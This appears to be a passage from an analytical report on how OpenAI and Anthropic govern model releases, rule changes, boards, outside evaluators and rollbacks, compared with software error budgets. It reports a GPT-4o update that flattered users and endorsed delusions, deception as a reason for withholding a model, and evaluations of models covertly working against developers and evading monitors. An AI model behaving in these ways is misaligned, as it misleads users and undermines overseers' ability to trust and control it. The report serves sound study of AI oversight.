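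The employees' assurances matter because people may have relied on them. If someone joined Anthropic, or defended it in public, because it had promised to stop, they could not undo that decision when the promise changed.

In Anthropic's defence, GovAI points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. It still promises protections at least as strong as its current ones for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also maintains that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while others continue. If so, it changed the rule before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule, whereas a software team that loosens its SLO during a freeze is escaping a penalty it has already incurred.

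### A narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4

A smaller amendment in May 2025 looks more like changing the reliability target during a release freeze. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, its set of safeguards for models that could help people make such weapons. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

The change log in Anthropic's current policy confirms the narrowing. The standard previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee stealing the model for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone.

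Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using the model without safeguards. It thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals. Second, it argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

The first reason is less convincing if the thief publishes the weights, because anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without Anthropic's filters. The second reason depends on numbers that Anthropic did not give. If ten employees could steal the model and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, the risk of theft would be about 1% a year. That may be small compared with the risk of a jailbreak, but it isn't obviously negligible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

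The change log doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4 would have failed the older standard, so the launch may not have required the amendment. Anthropic also explained the change publicly, unlike a team that quietly relabels its SLO as aspirational. But Anthropic narrowed a requirement eight days before first releasing a model under it, so outsiders can reasonably suspect that the launch influenced the amendment.

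### Who may change the rule

Anyone who can amend a framework can also remove the conditions attached to its exceptions. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and sends its recommendation through the usual process to the chief executive or a designated person. The same executive therefore decides both whether to accept a model's remaining risk and how the company defines that risk, unless the board intervenes.

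OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a stricter procedure for updates. The SAG, the executive leadership and several named officers, such as the general counsel, may propose them, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to two boards or board committees "for oversight", which does not require their approval.

| Framework | Who decides on a change | Notice |
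| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | The chief executive or a designated person, after advice from the SAG | No period specified |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No final approver named; the legal department oversees the process | Changes and reasons within 30 days after a material update |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Publication on or before the date the change takes effect |

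When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rules for those risks are therefore easier to change than the rules in the newer document.

None of the three documents guarantees the public advance notice of rule changes. Anthropic could publish a weaker rule and release a model under it the same day. A requirement of, say, 60 days' notice would keep the old rule in force for the launch that prompted the change, though a company could still weaken its rules. The requirement would also delay improvements, so a company might apply it only to changes that reduce protection.

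Anthropic updated its policy four times in the 134 days after it issued version 3.0, reaching version 3.4. That is about one update every five weeks. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

Versions 3.3 and 3.4 also revised thresholds. The July revision concerned how much AI must be accelerating AI research for a model to count as highly capable. One way to meet that threshold is for progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI made a large contribution.

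Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and would now run at 0.5 without AI tools, perhaps because good research ideas have become harder to find. If the tools bring it back to 1, they have doubled what the rate would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in this case. It says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate doesn't suggest. The reasoning is sensible, but the revision also affects when Anthropic has a duty to delay, because that duty applies only to highly capable models.

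In a broader change, OpenAI's version 2 removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, on the grounds that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and moved the subject to other company rules. After that, a model's ability to manipulate voters, however strong, could not by itself trigger the framework's requirements.

Amendments can also make rules stricter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that when OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, it was also applying tougher safeguards as it scaled up the later stages of training. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

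A company can also leave an outdated rule in place and set a new standard elsewhere. Version 2 still had no detailed safeguards for Critical models on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model and discussed which safeguards it required. OpenAI may have chosen good safeguards, but a company that sets a standard while preparing to launch the only model it applies to probably already knows that the model can meet it.

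### Deciding that a model needs no review

A company doesn't need an exception if its framework doesn't cover the model. At OpenAI, the SAG has the final say when coverage is unclear, but version 2 of its framework doesn't specify who decides whether a case is unclear. If the product team is confident that an update is minor, the question may never reach the SAG.

The best-known dispute concerns GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a safety report. OpenAI explained that it was not a frontier model, but critics had reason to question this. Obsolete notes that OpenAI advertised large improvements in coding and instruction following over GPT-4o, its flagship model of that type. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI had also committed to testing frontier models before release and publishing the results.

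OpenAI's position was defensible if "frontier" meant its most capable models of any kind. Version 2, published the day after the launch, gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models, and both belong to a separate series of models that reason at length before answering. A model could easily be better than GPT-4o without being more dangerous than o1. But OpenAI had not always published a safety report by the time it released a frontier model. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before publishing the safety report that called it one.

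The missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped its internal review, because a company can test a model and keep the results to itself. The SAG's power under version 2 also concerns whether the framework covers a model, not whether the public gets a report. But outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4.1 and found it safe or had decided that no review was necessary. OpenAI could have settled most of the argument with a short public statement of which tests it had run and who had decided that they were enough.

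Version 2 also made it easier to exempt later models from further safety measures. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High capability, smaller or specially trained versions of it ordinarily need no further measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was glad the framework was updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that it had dropped a promise to test versions trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

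A series of small updates is harder to judge than one large one. Suppose OpenAI would investigate a model that solved 55% of the tasks in a hacking test. The original model solves 40%, and each update adds four percentage points. The fourth update brings the score to 56%, but if the team compares each version only with the one before it, it may not notice that the model has passed 55%.

Regular reviews handle this better than reviews that happen only when somebody notices a jump. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts more efficient methods. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left too little time to improve the tests. Its current Risk Reports cover all models in public use, whether or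 not anyone considers the latest update significant.

OpenAI introduced something similar in its Frontier Governance Framework. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It skips the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exemption avoids wasted work, but it depends on a launch date. If a check falls on 1 June and OpenAI postpones a launch from 25 June to September, users could spend the summer with a model whose report is out of date. The framework has no explicit rule for this case.

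### The Deployment Safety Board

Before version 2, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability by either company. In principle, this was stronger than the SAG's advisory role, because neither company could release such a model without the consent of a group that included people from the other.

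Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that some employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4.

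In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported two further episodes. In the first, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when one director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. In the second, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the joint board. When she checked, the company's top lawyer did not confirm this.

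The report of the Indian test is the best supported of the three because of Microsoft's reversal. The other two come from an account of the conflict that led to Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, so the people involved had reasons to remember events differently. The exchange with Murati also doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. But each report describes a failure that a formal right of approval does not prevent. An approval board can't refuse a test it doesn't know about, and directors who are misinformed about its decisions can't supervise it.

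Software companies can enforce approvals by configuring the release system not to install a new version until the approver has signed electronically. A similar lock on a model's weights would have made it harder to run the test in India before anyone asked the board. The lock would not have helped with GPT-4 Turbo if somebody had configured the system to exempt that model.

### Compared with a silver bullet

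A stakeholder at a software company who uses a silver bullet, the token that lets one launch through a freeze, at least has fewer left afterwards. None of the routes at AI developers has such a limit:

| Route | Named approver | Limited number | Public record | Later review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silver bullet, as Heggs describes it | The stakeholder who holds the token | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
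| OpenAI's competitor clause | None specific to the clause | No | Public acknowledgement | No date set |
| Anthropic's argument from competitors' risk | The chief executive and the officer, plus the board and the Trust if it plays a major role | No | Risk Report, with redactions | The next Risk Report covers changes in safeguards |
| Amending OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a designated person | No | New version | The company reviews the framework at least once a year |
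| Amending Anthropic's policy | The board | No | New version and change log | Roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Deciding that OpenAI's framework does not cover a model | The SAG, but only in unclear cases | No | None required | Six-monthly check for the most capable models |

A fixed number of exceptions would make little sense for the competitor clause. An executive with two permits a year to release a hacking model with weaker safeguards might save them for the most valuable launches, which could also be the most dangerous. A limit is more useful for scope decisions. After three updates without a full review, for instance, a company could require one for the fourth, however minor it seemed. In the hacking example, that rule would have required a full review of the update that brought the score to 56%.

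The routes also differ in how long they last. A silver bullet covers only one launch, while an amendment covers every later model until somebody changes it back. The competitor clause falls in between. If the competitor improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to improve its own to stay ahead, but it would notice only if somebody there kept checking. When GitLab gave a team a looser target, it set a date for reviewing the exception, and OpenAI could do the same with any safeguard it lowers because of a competitor.

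## Boards, outside evaluators and law above the chief executive

A CTO who settles a dispute over a freeze is usually senior to both sides, but the chief executive of an AI developer may be one of the sides. If Sam Altman wants to release a model and OpenAI's safety staff advise against it, Altman or someone he has designated makes the decision under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Anyone who wants a different decision has to turn to the board, people outside the company or the law.

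Many of these people can inspect a model or the reasons for releasing it, but few can stop the release. Inspectors depend on somebody else to act on what they find, while directors who can stop a release need somebody to tell them when they should.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework (2023) made the chief executive the default decision-maker but allowed the board to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The board could therefore block a release or order a different one, such as a release only to trusted customers.

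Under the beta version, the board also received a monthly report from the Preparedness team. It automatically got a copy of any case that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) forwarded to the chief executive, so a chief executive who rejected the SAG's advice could not easily hide that from the board.

In May 2024 OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee that at first included Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the SSC would become independent. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee, along with the full board, would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

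That wording leaves open whether the SSC can act without the rest of the board. Five months later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* gave the authority to the SSC and did not mention the full board. Neither document specifies who decides that a concern has been addressed. If the committee decides, it can prolong a delay indefinitely, which amounts to a veto, but if the chief executive decides, he can end the delay by announcing a new safeguard.

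OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learns about major releases from briefings by the company's leadership, which is awkward when the leadership is a party to the dispute. But OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, so a director who doubts a briefing can ask the people who ran the tests.

The committee's power grew when OpenAI restructured. After talks with the attorneys general of California, where the company is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, OpenAI decided that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. Both officials supervise charities, and in October 2025 they accepted the restructuring on conditions. Under one of these, the SSC, as a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the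 release.

Under that condition, a chief executive can't overcome the committee's objection by showing that a model complies with the Preparedness Framework or by weakening the framework. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may observe meetings of the business's board, but he isn't a member of it.

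Whether the SSC has ever stopped a release is not publicly known. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings are confidential. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether the SSC has done so, because neither *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the committee.

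Outsiders can't distinguish a committee that privately gets safeguards improved before each launch from one that never objects. OpenAI could make the difference visible by publishing each year how many releases its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed or changed, without naming the models.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the legal authority, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, also signed the letter.

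Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and he later joined the SSC. The directors could remove the chief executive but could not keep the company running without him, because its value lay mostly in people who were free to leave.

OpenAI published the beta framework a month later, while trying to improve its governance after these events, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The new board gained a written right to reverse the chief executive's decisions soon after he had returned against the old board's wishes.

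The episode is only partial evidence of what would happen if the SSC tried to stop a release. A law firm hired by the board later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Delaying a model is also a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, because nobody loses a job and the company can release the model later. But a chief executive could threaten to resign over a delay, and after what happened in 2023, directors would have to take that threat seriously.

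The staff's support brought Altman back, but they might side with the SSC against him if it delayed a model that many of them considered dangerous. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier in 2026.

### Employees who write to the committee

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on safety and alignment there. They then wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They feared that their former colleagues would be afraid to raise concerns, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

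The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, during METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him attributing his dismissal to his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

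OpenAI denies this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI keeps the details of such cases private, so outsiders can't check either account.

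Even if OpenAI is right, an employee thinking of contacting the SSC now has to consider whether the company might treat it as a breach of trust. That could cut the committee off from its best source of information when it most needs one. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stating that safety staff may always contact the SSC, and by requiring the committee's consent before the company dismisses anyone who has contacted the committee in the past year. However, an employee who expected to be dismissed for a good reason could then write to the committee just to get protection.

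### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides the powers above its chief executive between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust so that it would eventually choose a majority of the directors. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) gives both bodies a role in safety decisions, and the rules on directors and corporate changes come from Anthropic's corporate documents:

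| Matter | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Risk Report | No approval needed | May request an outside review |
| Risk Report in which competitors' risk plays a major role | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Must approve | Must be consulted |
| Major change to the company or its business | Decides | Must be told |
| Choice of directors | No vote on the Trust's seats | Elects and removes the directors in those seats |

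The Trust can therefore veto only one kind of safety decision. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve an ordinary Risk Report that the trustees consider too optimistic, the trustees can ask for an outside review, but they can't stop the release themselves.

The trustees could replace directors who refused to act, and the new directors could overrule or replace the chief executive. This threat is powerful over several years but poorly suited to a launch planned for next week. The arrangement works better if the trustees choose directors who will object without prompting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director, so he takes part when a dispute about his own decision reaches the board.

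A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision because the Trust was an experiment that might go wrong, but it means the Trust's powers are safest when its decisions don't cost investors much.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic says it made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, since some of the information would help attackers or competitors.

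Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in a few categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks is unjustified, without revealing the redacted content.

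METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's middle tier of evaluators see less but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. An outsider who reads that an independent organisation has assessed Claude would have to know its tier to tell how much access it had and whether it could publish freely.

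OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
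| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a list of approved contacts approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there is no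 standard yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The restriction on conversations matters more than the missing Slack access for discovering disputes with the chief executive. An employee who believes Altman has ignored a warning is unlikely to tell Apollo about it with OpenAI's representative involved. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

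In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four choices but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He hopes it is a step towards fuller access, and says nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. According to ITPro, political pressure forced it to. Both could be right, because no law required the programme but OpenAI had just had a very bad summer.

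Neither company has announced that its evaluators can delay a release. Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for an agency that can issue orders to the bank. METR can only publish and rely on directors, customers or legislators to act. Its report may also come out after the launch. If METR finds a serious problem ten days before a launch and needs six weeks to write a report, users will have had the model for more than a month before the public learns of the problem. The company might still delay the launch, because it knows what the report will contain.

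A developer could give an outside evaluator the power to block a launch by promising not to release a model without the evaluator's approval. OpenAI and Microsoft once gave their joint Deployment Safety Board a similar power, and OpenAI (2023) named GPT-4 as the first model the board reviewed. But such a promise would put more pressure on the evaluator. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work, and a nonprofit that blocked a valuable launch might not be invited back. An evaluator that can only publish its conclusions has less power, but it may also have less reason to soften them.

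### The White House accord and OpenAI's shared limits

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to the Associated Press, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic and OpenAI both link their evaluators to the accord, but their programmes differ considerably in what evaluators may see and whom they may talk to, so a pledge that both satisfy does not require very much. The board committee could be more useful because directors, unlike auditors, can give orders to a chief executive. But OpenAI already had the SSC, and a company setting up a new committee can give it much weaker powers than the SSC obtained in October 2025.

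OpenAI has since proposed limits that would apply to every developer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

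The thresholds would depend mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier, in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over a set of texts the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower figure is better:

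typical probability of the correct token = e^(−log-perplexity)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures. If the logarithm is natural, they convert as follows:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
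| 0.80 | 45% | Below this level, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This is quite close to an error budget policy, because developers would agree on a number in advance and could not cross it until they fixed the underlying problem.

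The number is harder to use than an error count. Between 0.80 and 0.76, the typical probability rises by only about two percentage points, yet OpenAI saw a large change in what its models could do. A developer that measured perplexity on slightly easier texts could appear to be on the other side of the limit. Pachocki concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable in other ways. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports.

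OpenAI's post does not specify who would enforce the limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said its details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In an earlier policy statement, OpenAI wanted shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and offered to start a voluntary effort with other developers even without government support.

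In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the federal government be required to evaluate the most capable models before their release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). There is a case for leaving that decision to companies, since a cautious regulator could hold up harmless models for months. But a developer that is falling behind its competitors could then release a model despite a worrying evaluation.

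### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how its internal governance ensures it follows its own rules and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require an audit or state approval of models. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is little compared with the value of a major launch.

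SB 53 does more for employees who disagree with their chief executive. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law. A large developer must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report doesn't go to any officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing, so one that accuses the chief executive goes to the directors without going through him.

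A researcher who can't wait a quarter because a launch is two weeks away can go straight to the attorney general or a federal authority, and SB 53 protects that too. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who takes a concern to an outside nonprofit such as METR, which is not one of its listed recipients. An employee who gives METR confidential information therefore has to rely on the company's permission. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, but if he and the company disagree about how far that permission went, SB 53 may not help him.

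California's attorney general can also sue. The state filed a suit against OpenAI in November 2026, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A court can order a company to change its behaviour, but the state sued four months after the attack.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a similar published framework. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Faster reports help the state to inspect, but they still arrive after the incident.

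European law comes closest to providing a power to stop a developer from offering a model. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must give the top level of responsibility to its board or another independent body, so it can't leave everything to its chief executive. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations in many cases and forbids retaliation against staff who report risks to the authorities. The AI Act, which also binds companies that haven't signed the code, lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can do this only for the European market, so the same model could remain available in the United States.

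These rules mostly concern models that customers can use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sometimes covers models used only by its own staff, but only for the risk that a model evades human oversight. A researcher who objects to the way OpenAI uses an unreleased model to write its code may therefore have little to appeal to except the SSC.

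## Stopping training and reverting models already in use

During a dispute about a launch, users still have the old model, but when a faulty model is already in use or a training run is going wrong, any time spent deciding adds to the damage. An on-call SRE can revert a faulty software release and tell its developers afterwards. AI developers have stopped training or reverted a model several times since 2025, but they have rarely named the person who gave the order.

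### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of the dates:

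| Date | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

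OpenAI made its first change about three days after it began releasing the faulty version and about two days after that version reached all users.

Before the launch, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those that covered its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

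OpenAI then launched the update based on the test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The second account attributes the decision to "we" without identifying a person or role.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured those same ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. The testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec has an entire section on not being sycophantic.

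An error budget would not have caught the problem either, unless OpenAI had found a way to count sycophantic answers. Suppose the target was 99.9% acceptable answers over four weeks, and the update spoiled one answer in 100 for four days:

allowance = 0.001 × 28 × 24 × 60 = 40 minutes of complete failure

this update = 0.01 × 4 × 24 × 60 = 58 minutes

The update would have used nearly one and a half times the error budget. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A monitoring system that counted only crashes and slow replies would have shown no problem all weekend.

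### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to the company paying too much attention to short-term feedback, and does not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to launch despite them. The software developer Willison (2025) had called it "relatively thin", but was delighted with the second account, which reminded him of a good postmortem after an outage. Software companies often leave individuals' names out of postmortems so that people will speak openly. OpenAI could have left names out and still explained whether a product manager, a research lead or the chief executive had made the decision.

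The launch did not break OpenAI's rules at the time, which did not require anyone to follow the testers' advice. Only some safety tests could block a release, and those mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it used the results mainly to track progress.

After reverting the model, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models first. It concluded that no launch is "small", and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

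These promises give testers' impressions more weight, but they don't settle how much unease is enough. Suppose 20 people test each update, and each has a 10% chance of disliking a perfectly good one as a matter of taste. If they form their opinions independently, the number of objections needed to block a launch makes a big difference:

| Objections needed to block | Chance of blocking a good update |
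| --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 4% |

With a threshold of one objection, OpenAI would hardly ever release anything, but with a threshold of five it might ignore three testers who had noticed something real. A company can avoid a fixed number by having someone weigh the objections, but then it needs to name that person. OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve" each model's behaviour before launch but didn't say who would do so. It seems to have taken the substance of the promise seriously, since deception was one of the reasons it gave in 2026 for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

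### A quick repair and a full reversion

OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night because it could do so quickly, and the change reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared to restore the old version. SREs do much the same when they redirect traffic away from a failing server before repairing it.

The prompt may also have been part of the problem. According to Fortune, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used before and after the reversion, and compared them to find wording that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI instead blames training, where it combined several changes that each looked beneficial. It thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If that is right, a new prompt could only hide the fault, and OpenAI had to replace the weights.

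The replacement took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a careless reversion could have done more harm than leaving the flattering model in place for a few more hours. Still, OpenAI took longer to decide to replace the model than to replace it. An on-call engineer with the authority to revert could have shortened the delay by part of the weekend, but only if they had recognised that a model with excellent ratings was faulty.

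### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI had trouble replacing a model that many people did not consider faulty. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a friend. The next day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

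On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It went ahead despite further protests. ChatGPT has several hundred million users, so 0.1% is several hundred thousand people, and about two weeks' notice probably seemed short to them.

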